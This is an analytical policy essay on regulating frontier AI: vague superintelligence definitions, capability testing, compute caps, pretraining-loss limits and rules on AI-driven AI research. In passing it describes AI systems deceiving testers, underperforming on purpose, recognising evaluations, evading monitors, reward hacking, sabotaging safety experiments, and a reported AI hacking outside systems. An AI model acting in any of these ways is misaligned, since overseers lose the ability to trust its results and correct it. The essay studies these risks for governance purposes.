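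On a natural reading, the phrase "match or exceed human cognitive performance" already covers the best present models. A model only has to match human performance, and "human" without qualification suggests an ordinary person. A defence lawyer could answer that a broad range of tasks must include those employers pay for, and that models still fail at many of these. Twenty years in prison shouldn't depend on which side of that argument a jury prefers. American courts can also strike down a criminal law if an ordinary person can't tell what it prohibits.

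The list of tasks matters as much as the choice of human. A regulator who counts algebra, geometry and number theory as three domains will find superhuman ability in more domains than one who counts mathematics once. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus supports an AI agency and is open to a temporary pause, but he opposes the bill in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), partly because he thinks it is naive to expect that AI can easily be measured against people. He also fears that the bill's vagueness would let authoritarians "play games with the rules".

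A stricter definition avoids these problems, but a ban based on it may take effect too late. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre calls full AGI a very high threshold that no individual person meets, because it combines the abilities of many top experts. A system could be dangerously good at biology and hacking long before it reached that level in history or law.

The second part of Sanders and Casar's definition, on disempowering humanity, is meant for such systems. It comes closer to what people fear, but no one can safely test it by letting a system try. Whether a system could overthrow a government also depends on its access and resources. A model on an isolated computer can do far less than the same model with internet access, money and a thousand copies of itself, so a regulator would have to decide under which conditions to judge it.

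### Banning the warning signs

The bill also covers systems well short of superintelligence. According to Reason, it lists six "precursor" traits that might lead to superintelligence. These include automating or greatly accelerating AI research, getting around restrictions and hacking into computers, helping design weapons of mass destruction, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions. The bill would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that showed even one of these traits. It uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and doesn't define it.

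Reason argues that this would outlaw today's leading models. The sponsors' press release supports that argument, since it says current models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". The self-modification trait covers even more systems, including the Darwin Gödel Machine and perhaps a customer-service agent that retrains itself on its mistakes. If courts read the list literally, a ban on superintelligence would become a ban on some ordinary kinds of machine learning, and the definition of superintelligence would hardly matter.

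The sponsors have a good reason to act before superintelligence exists. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary who signed the Statement, compares the risk to nuclear war in *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI. Browne recalls that before the first atomic test, physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, calculated that this was extremely unlikely, and went ahead. Leading AI scientists have no comparable calculation, and they warn that they see no technical means of controlling an AI more intelligent than people. A law that applied only once such a system was running would therefore be useless. But this argument only justifies banning capabilities that are dangerous in themselves or close to the final step to superintelligence. The capacity to deceive humans is neither, since any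 chatbot that can bluff at poker has it.

Reason also objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones, but this objection is weaker. A developer usually can't know exactly what a model will be able to do until it has trained the model, so it could build an illegal system while intending only to build a better product. A law that punished only intentional violations would miss the most likely kind. Recklessness, however, generally means ignoring a known risk, and a developer can't know the risk of exceeding a capability limit that nobody has identified.

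### What "easily modified" would require a regulator to know

A capability test measures a model in a particular set-up, which includes the prompt, the tools the model can use, the time it has to work and any training it received after its main training. To decide whether someone can "easily" modify the model to exhibit a capability, a regulator needs the model's highest score across every set-up that is easy to create. The regulator can test only some of these set-ups, so the highest score it finds is a lower bound on what the model can do.

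A test score is a lower bound on what a model can do, and it can be far too low. The Darwin Gödel Machine rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench with the same model weights. A regulator with a limit of 40% would have cleared the model if it had tested only the first agent. Training after pretraining can also make a large difference, as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 showed.

"Easily" could refer to money, skill or time. A change that takes OpenAI's engineers an afternoon might be impossible for a small company, and one that needs $100,000 of computing might be easy for a state. Lawmakers could make the word more precise by giving the regulator a fixed amount of compute, such as 1% of what was used to train the original model, to try to raise the model's score. For a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, that would be about seven hours on the ten thousand chips in the earlier example. This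 would produce a better lower bound, but someone else might still raise the score further with the same amount of compute.

The answer can also change after the test. Suppose a model passes in January, and in June a researcher publishes a better way to connect models to tools. The model may now be easy to modify into an illegal one, even though its weights are the same. Since the bill bans possession, a company could start breaking the law just by keeping the model. If the weights are public, nobody can recall every copy.

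A lower bound on a model's capabilities is still useful to a prosecutor. If a model designs a working bioweapon in a test, it has that capability, and failing a later test wouldn't disprove it. It is harder for a regulator to certify that a model lacks a capability. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) conclude in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that testing alone isn't enough to establish that a critical computer system is safe when the required confidence is very high.

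If a system passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure, a regulator can be 95% confident that it fails less than about once in 1,000 uses of the same kind. To show with the same confidence that it fails less than once in a million uses, the regulator would need about three million tests without a failure. Even that assumes that real use resembles the tests, but a hacker looks for inputs that nobody tested. Results are least trustworthy for a model that can deceive humans, another trait on the bill's list, because it might do badly on purpose.

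Bloomfield and Rushby's dependability approach therefore also requires a thorough understanding of a system's internal design and operation. Engineers can often provide this for conventional software. Nobody can yet provide it for a large language model, because developers train its weights instead of designing them one by one.

### Autonomy, generality and intelligence together

Aguirre wants to stop AI that combines high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. Systems that lack at least one of these properties could continue as what *Keep the Future Human* calls "Tool AI", which people control and use for their own purposes. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins may far outperform any biologist, but only at that task. A driverless car acts on its own, but within a narrow domain. A chatbot that only answers questions can discuss almost anything but has little autonomy.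 Aguirre argues that such tools could deliver almost everything people want from AI and are probably manageable in principle.

This approach has a clear advantage over a single scale of intelligence. It would allow a superhuman protein model that a badly worded ban on superhuman performance might cover, and it focuses on systems that could pursue goals across many domains without supervision. Hawley's bill similarly combines autonomy, general ability and potential self-modification. Each extra condition joined by "and" reduces the number of systems covered, whereas Sanders and Casar join the two parts of their definition with "or", so a system need meet only one.

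Marcus recommends wording by Aguirre that puts this into practice. It would still allow narrow tools, and systems expected to stay well below the current frontier in software development, cyber operations and autonomy. Developers could build anything with more combined intelligence, generality and autonomy only if they could "demonstrate with high assurance to a capable independent authority" that they had enough control over it. Marcus prefers this to a permanent ban because it gives companies an incentive to solve the safety problem.

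To apply the word "combined", a regulator needs a formula. Suppose it scores each property out of ten. One system gets nine for intelligence, nine for generality and two for autonomy, while another gets six for each. If the regulator adds the scores, the first system ranks higher, with 20 points against 18. If it multiplies them, the second ranks higher, with 216 against 162. Multiplication is closer to Aguirre's idea, because a very low score on one property lowers the result more than it would in a sum.

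Autonomy is also the easiest of the three to change. A developer can turn a chatbot into an agent without changing its weights, by letting it run commands and call itself repeatedly. A rule that permits a highly capable general model because it lacks autonomy therefore has to control how people use the model, and it raises the same question about easy modification as Sanders and Casar's summary. Aguirre's proposal is better than theirs mainly because it requires the developer to prove that a system is safe, rather than requiring the regulator to prove that the system is superintelligent.

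### Could any test decide the question?

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca and colleagues, 2021), first circulated in 2016, argues that the difficulty is more than practical. It uses a classic result in the theory of computation to show that no general procedure can determine whether a program will harm people.

The classic result concerns the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program with a given input will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed in the 1930s that no procedure can do this for every program. If someone claims to have written a program, H, that always gives the right answer, a critic can write a second program that uses H to predict what the second program itself will do, and then does the opposite. If H predicts that it will stop, it runs forever, and vice versa. H is wrong either way, so no such H can exist.

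The argument then goes from halting to harm, in steps that Yampolskiy quotes in *On Controllability of AI* (2020):

1. Assume that there is a procedure, Harm(R, D), that correctly decides for every program R and every input D whether running R on D will harm humans.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program that first runs T on I, in a way that can't hurt anyone, and then, if T stops, does something harmful.
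3. The new program harms people if T stops on I, and only then.
4. Harm could therefore solve the halting problem. To find out whether T stops, one would ask whether the new program is harmful.
5. Nothing can solve the halting problem for every program, so the procedure in step 1 can't exist.

For example, let T check the even numbers from four upwards and stop at the first one that isn't the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, is that no such number exists. Anyone who correctly certified the new program as harmless would have proved the conjecture.

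Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that computation also cannot guarantee the containment of a superintelligence, because any reliable containment procedure would have to recognise harm in advance. The same construction works for recognising superintelligence. Replacing the harmful act in step 2 with a program that behaves superintelligently, if one could exist, produces a new program that shows superintelligence only if T stops. A perfect superintelligence detector could therefore also solve the halting problem.

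The proof is sound, but it matters little for a regulator. Yampolskiy, who is pessimistic about controlling AI, points out that it holds "only for arbitrary programs". A regulator has to judge only the few programs that companies submit, and *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) notes that the halting result does not rule out a procedure that gives correct answers in some cases.

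The regulator can also answer "cannot tell" instead of "safe" or "unsafe", and refuse permission whenever it does. Compilers for many programming languages already work like this. Before a program runs, the compiler checks, for instance, that the program never treats text as a number. It rejects any program it can't verify, including some that would have run correctly. The theorem guarantees that a checker like this will sometimes reject a harmless program, but the checker never has to approve a harmful one.

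Real computers are also finite, and the halting problem is solvable for a program that must stop within a fixed number of steps. A language model that can write at most 10,000 tokens always stops. This doesn't help a regulator much in practice, because a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of a thousand tokens each, which is too many to test. But that is an ordinary problem of testing and has nothing to do with Turing's theorem.

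A rule of refusing whatever the regulator cannot assess would currently block every frontier model if no one understands the inside of one well enough to give high assurance about it. The licensing system would then be, in effect, a moratorium until the science improved. Supporters of the Statement would accept that, since they want no superintelligence before scientists agree that it is safe. Companies would say that the licensing system was really a ban. The rule also can't apply to all software, so the law still has to identify which projects need permission, using something that an inspector can check before training begins.

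## Can a numerical limit on training hold capability down?

Training compute comes closest to what such an inspector needs, because a developer has to estimate it before reserving the chips. The European Union and California have both written compute thresholds into law. Developers may cross either threshold if they accept the duties that follow, so neither is a cap.

### What the legal thresholds trigger

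The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its compute, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

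California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material change, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Developers above the threshold must publish a transparency report on each model they release. Those with annual revenues of more than $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The bill sets no particular standards for these documents, according to a California State Assembly analysis. A company could train a model with 10²⁸ operations and comply with SB 53 by describing honestly how it handles the risks.

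GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later laws. Companies design and disclose their own safeguards, and officials can check the claims. New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Disclosure laws can be narrow. SB 53 did not cover a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's AI broke into outside systems, according to Pho's *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026).

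To turn a threshold into a cap, lawmakers would have to forbid training above it. Sanders and Casar's bill would do this at 10²⁵ operations until the department it would create was ready to issue charters.

### Why regulators count operations

A regulator can work out a planned model's training compute without defining intelligence, either from the number of weights and training tokens or from the number of chips and how long they will run. The two answers should roughly agree, so a company that lied about one would also have to falsify the other.

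Large training runs are also expensive. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second per chip, 10²⁶ operations take about 69 million chip-hours. That would cost about $140 million at $2 per chip-hour and take 29 days on 100,000 chips. Universities and small companies can't afford such a run, so a threshold at this level doesn't restrict them, even without a special exemption. A run at the EU's threshold would cost about $14 million.

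The number of operations is an imprecise measure of training because chips can work with numbers of different precision. Nvidia's Rubin chips do 8-bit arithmetic 4.4 times as fast as 16-bit arithmetic, according to a reply by Vladimir Nesov in the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). SB 53 counts every operation equally, and a fixed cap that did the same would favour developers who use fewer, more precise operations, even if their training costs just as much.

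### How better methods erode a cap

Suppose a government bans training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP because of what models of that size can do today. If better methods divide the compute needed for any capability by g each year, then after t years the same capability needs

C(t) = 10²⁶ / gᵗ

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP now would need 10²⁵ after about 15 months and 10²⁴ after about 31. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would cost only about $1.4 million at the price above, and a thousand chips could finish it in a month.

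Because estimates of the rate vary widely, the table also gives a slower and a faster case. The slower case uses Tadepalli's estimate of 2.5-fold a year. The faster case assumes that AI doubles the pace at which methods improve, so a sixfold gain takes six months instead of a year. The last column shows how much compute it would take, using today's methods, to match a model trained at the cap two years from now.

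| Efficiency gain per year | Time until 10²⁵ FLOP is enough | Time until 10²⁴ FLOP is enough | What a 10²⁶ cap allows after two years, in today's terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 30 months | 60 months | 6 × 10²⁶ |
| 6-fold | 15 months | 31 months | 4 × 10²⁷ |
| 36-fold | 8 months | 15 months | 1 × 10²⁹ |

A cap that never changed would still slow progress, because developers could no longer add compute. Suppose that without the cap, the compute used in the largest runs would quadruple every year, while better methods made each unit of compute six times as effective. Together, these gains would be equivalent to a 24-fold annual increase in compute. Under the cap, only the sixfold gain from methods would remain, so growth would continue at a little over half its former exponential rate (ln 6 / ln 24 ≈ 0.56).

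The calculation probably overstates how fast small runs catch up, because many methods, like the transformer, improve efficiency mainly at large scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers, in which one change to a model's design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ FLOP and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵ FLOP. If researchers measure a sixfold gain on their largest runs, someone training with a hundredth of the compute may get only part of it. In that case, 10²⁴ FLOP might not be enough until well after the 31st month.

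Even so, Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ operations suggests that erosion has gone further than outsiders thought. Kaplan's December article says some of these models advanced the frontier. According to backslashN, Anthropic confirmed that the count includes reinforcement learning. Nesov had guessed that the initial training of the Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, but now thinks several of them probably took less than 10²⁶. The developer can count its operations exactly, but outsiders who estimate them from prices and chip speeds can be wrong by a factor of several.

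Most of Anthropic's 2026 releases therefore fall below SB 53's threshold for a frontier model. Anthropic may still be covered, because the definition quoted in the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* includes anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a single model above the threshold. Nesov thinks Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, were probably above it.

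backslashN called the disclosure "really bad news" for proposed treaties that rely on monitoring compute. Nesov replied that it depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and methods discovered since then are worth a factor of three, a developer would still need 10²⁶ to match it. These are guesses, but they describe a cap that would have lost a factor of three in a single year.

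To hold capability steady against sixfold annual gains, a regulator would have to lower the cap from 10²⁶ to about 1.7 × 10²⁵ after one year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ after two. California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first recommendations for revising the state's definitions as due by 1 January 2027, with more every year. But Orrick describes this review as a response to "scope creep", in which cheaper computing brings more developers over the threshold. That is a reason to raise the threshold, even though better methods are a reason to lower it. A regulator who lowered it would soon be licensing start-ups and university laboratories, and compute would lose much of its appeal as a measure.

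### Capability that the count misses

SB 53 counts the computation used for reinforcement learning toward its threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but a developer can improve a model greatly with a small fraction of that amount. Suppose a model with 100 billion weights writes 64 attempts of 10,000 tokens each at a million problems. Writing a token takes about two operations per weight, and training on it takes about six, so the run uses roughly 5 × 10²³ operations, or 0.5 per cent of the threshold. How much the model improves depends on the problems and the grader, which aren't part of the operation count.

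A model can also perform better by using more compute when it answers. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* likens extra training to better intuition, and extra compute during use to slow, methodical thought. When OpenAI introduced o1, its first reasoning model, it published charts showing that accuracy on a mathematics competition rose with both kinds of compute. The compute axis is logarithmic, so each equal gain in accuracy requires multiplying the compute. If making an answer ten times longer adds ten points, going from 1,000 tokens to 100,000 adds 20 points and costs a hundred times as much. A cap on training doesn't prevent these gains. The user's budget limits them, but a government or a large company might pay a hundred times the normal price for an answer that mattered enough.

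The third route is distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model, the student, on the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. Suppose a teacher with 500 billion weights took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train and generates 2 trillion tokens. Training a student with 10 billion weights on those tokens takes 1.2 × 10²³ operations. Even if the law also counts the 2 × 10²⁴ operations the teacher used to generate the tokens, the student is far below both legal thresholds, although its abilities come from a model above them.

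Distillation is a smaller threat to a cap that applies to everyone. A student usually ends up somewhat weaker than its teacher, so if no teacher exceeds the cap, distillation alone won't take students far beyond what the cap allows. The danger comes from teachers trained before the cap or in countries that never adopted it. Distillation may also explain part of Anthropic's low figures. Nesov speculates that Claude Opus 4.8 learned partly from the larger Mythos 5. If so, a cap at 10²⁶ could have limited Opus 4.8 as well, by preventing Anthropic from training its teacher.

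### Pachocki's common limits

A limit on pretraining loss doesn't erode as training methods improve, because a better method lowers the loss just as more chips would. In a reaction that Mowshowitz collected, a METR employee writing in a personal capacity thought loss was a better basis for pacing than compute alone, since much of the recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency. Developers can also watch the loss fall during a training run and stop before it reaches the limit.

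Pachocki published the proposal on 22 November 2026 . Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes its main passage. It has three parts:

1. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when models reach a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be and warns that developers may not be testing for them. Existing methods of checking a model's behaviour will also get worse, partly because models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them.
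2. Before anyone uses such models, companies should agree on how to evaluate them and on how to attack each other's safety cases, the written arguments that a model is safe.
3. The first common limit, "based on perplexity and other measurements", would hold until companies reached a concrete safety milestone. Pachocki's example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, tools that read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Further limits, each with its own milestone, would follow.

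Companies could reach the first limit soon. OpenAI's published figures include a model at 0.76. At the rate METR has measured since February 2026, a fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take under five months, compared with almost three years at the earlier rate. Researchers would therefore have only months to invent a new way of monitoring AI before companies had to wait.

Pachocki acknowledged four difficulties, which Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, list for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development:

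- Companies' loss figures are hard to compare.
- A loss figure doesn't correspond to any particular danger. Yudkowsky remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss.
- Loss leaves out progress made after pretraining.
- Nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach. Some of any text is arbitrary, such as the name a programmer gives to a variable, so the floor is above zero. If it is 0.60, a fall from 0.76 to 0.70 covers more than a third of the remaining distance. If it is 0.30, the same fall covers about an eighth.

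Larsen and colleagues find the second and fourth difficulties less worrying than they look, because these mainly affect when to slow down, which they think should be now. This is reasonable for people who already want a slowdown. A company that doesn't would ask why it should stop at 0.70 and not 0.65, and Pachocki's forecast of unknown capabilities is a weak answer to that question.

### Two companies, two ways of splitting text

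Only part of the first difficulty is easy to fix. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token, so comparing loss per token directly would put Anthropic's models much closer to any common limit than they are.

For example, suppose two models predict the same page of computer code equally well, so the sum of −ln p over the page is 1,200 for both. One company's software splits the page into 1,500 tokens and the other's into 2,000, so the first company reports a loss of 0.80 per token and the second reports 0.60. A rule against losses below 0.70 would allow the first model but not the second. Dividing by the number of characters instead removes the discrepancy. If the page has 4,800 characters, both models score 0.25 per character.

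Three OpenAI employees quickly replied to such criticism that the company wasn't making a specific proposal and that the adjustment wasn't hard. They were right about the adjustment, but Davidmanheim's complaint is that a company seeking a common rule in good faith shouldn't leave its competitors to explain why the first version would be unfair to them. Comparisons within one company can also go wrong without the adjustment. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI's graph may not correct for the change in how it split text between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

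Choosing the text is harder. Each company has measured loss on its own code, so Kaplan's and Pachocki's curves can be compared only by their slopes. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily assemble a shared test set. The third party would have to keep the text secret, because a model trained on it would predict it too well. Ord worried about using code in particular, since recent models train on more of it. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured the loss of 19 models on code, web pages and miscellaneous text. The main result barely changed with the choice of text, which is reassuring about the use of code.

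### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool, partly because developers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be, but named three drawbacks to using it as a limit. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, gives the figures behind the first, that loss doesn't register reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. The differences among OpenAI's models are larger:

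| Model | Pretraining loss (approximate) | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

If the industry had agreed in early 2024 never to train a model to a loss below 0.90, OpenAI could still have built o1 and o3. The limit would have stopped GPT-4.5, which was less capable than either. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so nearly all the company's progress in that period came from reinforcement learning and other work after pretraining. Epoch AI's capability index began rising faster in 2024, during the same period, and a limit on loss would have done little to prevent that.

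The history is weaker evidence against a limit adopted now, because the limit would restrict pretraining, which developers are actively improving. OpenAI's pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3, and Mowshowitz describes the change from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 as a huge leap.

The second drawback Kaplan gives is that a developer can shift the number by changing how it trains the model or formats the test. The third is that a limit on loss would push companies barred from better pretraining to do much more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. oaoage's summary doesn't explain the danger, but a plausible reason is that reinforcement learning rewards whatever the grader scores highly, including tricks that nobody intended. This drawback is the most serious of the three, because a loss limit could make AI less safe even while making it less capable.

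Kaplan would track several numbers instead of one: overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic would share data with OpenAI and others and continue to help outside evaluators audit its efforts. Kaplan concedes that the evidence on these matters is preliminary and that there is no reliable science of alignment yet.

Several measures give a fuller picture than one, but they also give a company more room to argue. The company has to decide in advance which measure, at what level, would stop a training run. If any one of three can stop it, a faulty test will often trigger the rule. If stopping requires all three, a model that was very good at evading monitoring could continue training because it was only average at research. A model is also less likely to do badly on purpose when developers measure its loss, normally on the raw pretrained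 model, than when they test its capabilities. Pachocki's words "and other measurements" could cover Kaplan's list, so the two proposals are closer than the exchange suggests. They differ mainly on whether loss should set the first limit.

### Gaming the number

Larsen and colleagues show how a company could cheat, using the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. The model's loss would be infinite, because it assigns zero probability to a letter that sometimes occurs, but it could still be extremely capable.

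An auditor would notice that at once, but a subtler version needs only a small defect. Suppose a developer trains a model to give the correct token a probability of one in a billion at one position in every 200. The loss at each of those positions is −ln(10⁻⁹), or about 20.7, which adds about 0.10 to the average. A model with a true loss of 0.65 would then have a measured loss of 0.75 and pass a test that requires a loss of at least 0.70. After the test, a little more training could remove the defect.

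The same arithmetic shows that, even without cheating, one model can be more accurate than another and still have a higher loss. Suppose one model gives the right token a probability of 0.9 nine times out of ten and 0.01 the tenth time. Another gives it 0.8 eight times out of ten and 0.4 the other two times, when it rates a wrong token as more likely. The first model is right more often, but its loss is 0.56 and the second model's is 0.36, because the formula penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

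Auditors could read the training code and data, and briefly train the model themselves to see whether its loss suddenly drops. Larsen and colleagues think auditors would catch the worst abuses, but that some cases would be unclear. For example, a company might have good reasons to train its models to predict several tokens at once, or to fill gaps in the middle of a text, even though these methods also raise the standard loss. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, thinks it is surely easy to raise loss while barely harming the abilities a developer cares about. Davidmanheim replied that most other plausible measures are easier to game, although deliberately sabotaging a model's performance on a known dataset would be trivial.

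Somebody therefore has to judge, and Pachocki's post doesn't name anyone. Larsen and colleagues support the proposal provided that the judge is a reasonable third party. That party could be a government. According to Mowshowitz's *RTFB* (2026), SB 27, which Josh Becker introduced in California on 7 December 2026, could include absolute limits on capability that the state would adjust over time.

### How much would a loss limit slow AI?

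Ivanov tried to estimate how much progress would continue under a limit. Ivanov analyzed reasoning models with public weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, that had from 8 billion to 1 trillion weights. Ivanov then fitted a formula that predicts each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from its release date and its pretraining loss, adjusted for differences in tokens. The formula accounted for 90% of the variation in scores.

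Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year, so progress at a fixed loss was 52% as fast (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). If the same ratio held at the leading companies, a limit on loss could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. A gain of 16 points, the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, would then take about 28 months instead of 14.

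Ivanov doubts that the figure would apply directly under a limit, because the models in the sample came from developers who were also free to improve pretraining. Under a limit, those developers would move staff and chips to reinforcement learning, which might speed up progress at a fixed loss. Progress might instead slow if reinforcement learning eventually needs a better pretrained model. Larsen and colleagues consider it plausible that existing pretrained models are already good enough for reinforcement learning to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build more capable systems despite the limit.

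Larsen and colleagues also worry about overhang, progress that companies discover but can't yet use. Suppose a limit holds for a year while methods become six times as efficient. On the day it ends, every company can train a model as if it had six times the compute, and a year's delayed progress could arrive in one training run. A thief or a foreign competitor could use the better methods without waiting for the limit to end. A cap on compute also creates an overhang of chips if companies keep buying them. Larsen and colleagues still think the delay is worthwhile unless the later rush does more harm than the extra time does good, and they expect a smaller rush if regulators lift the limit gradually. They rate the proposal as good, but not as good as other ways of slowing AI.

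### What each number catches

The table compares a cap on total training compute, including reinforcement learning, with a limit on pretraining loss. It assumes honest reporting.

| Source of progress | Cap on training compute | Limit on pretraining loss |
|---|---|---|
| Larger pretraining runs | Catches it | Catches it |
| Better pretraining methods and data | Misses it | Catches it |
| More reinforcement learning | Catches it, but a little can go a long way | Misses it |
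| Better reinforcement learning methods | Misses it | Misses it |
| Longer computation at use | Misses it | Misses it |
| Distillation | Misses it, unless the teacher's training counts | Catches it only if the student's pretraining loss falls |
| Better tools and harnesses | Misses it | Misses it |

Regulators could reasonably adopt both limits. The loss limit would stop developers from using better pretraining methods to get more from a fixed amount of compute, and the compute cap would restrict the reinforcement learning that a loss limit would otherwise encourage. Together they would probably slow AI considerably, but they would not keep it below a chosen level of capability, because three of the seven rows list gains that neither limit would restrict. The Darwin Gödel Machine's gains, for instance, used no training compute and left the model's loss unchanged.

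Compute is better than loss for deciding which projects inspectors should visit, because it is known before training and hard to disguise. Loss is more informative about the resulting model, but a legal limit based on it would need a secret test set, auditors with access to training code, and an agreed reason for choosing one value over another. For the next year or so, it is more realistic for a few companies to use loss to set voluntary limits.

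Neither limit restricts the research that finds better methods, so the overhang grows while the limits last. Stein-Perlman considers this the basic mistake in any rule about finished models, and would instead restrict the compute that companies devote to AI research or make them wait before using new models.

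## Can rules limit the use of AI to build better AI?

A company that respects limits on both compute and loss can still use AI systems to search for better training methods. Some proposals therefore regulate the research itself. In Beijing in 2024, an international group of scientists, including winners of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, called for a red line on AI improving AI. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025), by Clymer, Duan and colleagues, restates it as a rule that no AI should be able to improve itself or another AI unless people explicitly approve and take part.

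The red line restricts how developers make a model, but not how capable the model may be. A company could build a superintelligence without crossing the line if its staff approved and assisted with every step.

### What counts as approval

Clymer and colleagues point out that nobody has settled what meaningful approval requires. On a loose reading, a manager who tells a group of AI agents to speed up the training code has approved whatever they do next. A strict reading would require a person to approve every action, which is no longer possible. Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions in August 2026. Checking each one for ten seconds would take about 2.8 million hours, or a month's full-time work for some 17,000 people. Anthropic's human reviewers see about 50 transcripts a week.

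A developer could have people check a random sample of the changes that AI makes to the training code. Suppose they review 1% of the changes and always recognise a bad one. If an agent has made the same mistake in 100 changes, the reviewers have a 63% chance of finding at least one of them. If there is only one bad change, the chance is 1%. Sampling can reveal repeated problems, such as an agent regularly skipping tests, but it will usually miss a single act of sabotage.

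Sabotage is one of the main risks Clymer and colleagues describe. An AI agent with goals of its own might falsify a safety experiment or insert a bug that delays one. They recommend that developers thoroughly understand how their systems are trained and tested, and not let AI assess the safety evidence unless there is a compelling reason to trust it. By that standard, signing off after reading only an AI's summary would not count as approval.

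Clymer and colleagues wanted this in place by the time AI automates most of a developer's research and engineering. That point comes when losing its AI agents would hurt the developer's productivity more than laying off half its engineers and researchers. If AI multiplies each person's output by s, losing the agents divides effective labour by s and the layoffs divide it by two, so the threshold is s = 2. Anthropic's research staff put their own figure at about four in March 2026, so the company would be below the threshold only if that estimate was more than about twice the true figure. Clymer and colleagues meant their thresholds to aid discussion, not to serve as legal triggers. They also warned in 2025 that most of the necessary safety practices take more than two years to prepare.

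### Approving each successor

A more practical rule would require approval only when a developer starts training a successor model, begins to use it internally or releases it. These decisions are rare enough for reviewers to spend weeks on each.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive outlined federal legislation along these lines in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Its five elements are risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside the companies, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. According to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026), companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using it internally. The government or its licensed testers could block internal training as well as public release. Existing disclosure laws such as California's SB 53 do not give officials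 this power.

Requiring approval for each new model would miss improvements to the software around a model, such as those the Darwin Gödel Machine makes. Getting reliable evidence for the reviewers is a harder problem. If AI has designed the new model, run the tests and drafted the report, the reviewers are judging the model on evidence prepared by its predecessor. They would need time and computing power to repeat some of the tests themselves.

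### Five tiers of automation

In July 2026, the *Economic Observer*, a Chinese newspaper, proposed five tiers of rules that become stricter as AI does more of the research. The article, which Huxiu republished as *当AI开始自己造自己* (2026), or "When AI Starts to Build Itself", criticizes OpenAI's and Anthropic's proposals because they regulate capabilities and catastrophic risks without dividing the improvement loop into parts.

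| Tier | What the AI does | What the rules would require |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Assists with ordinary research and development | Nothing extra |
| 2 | Optimises something automatically towards a fixed goal | An isolated environment and stored logs |
| 3 | Proposes its own hypotheses and changes a system's structure | Limits on resources and permissions; compulsory outside testing |
| 4 | Carries out most of the research and development | A special licence and continuous auditing |
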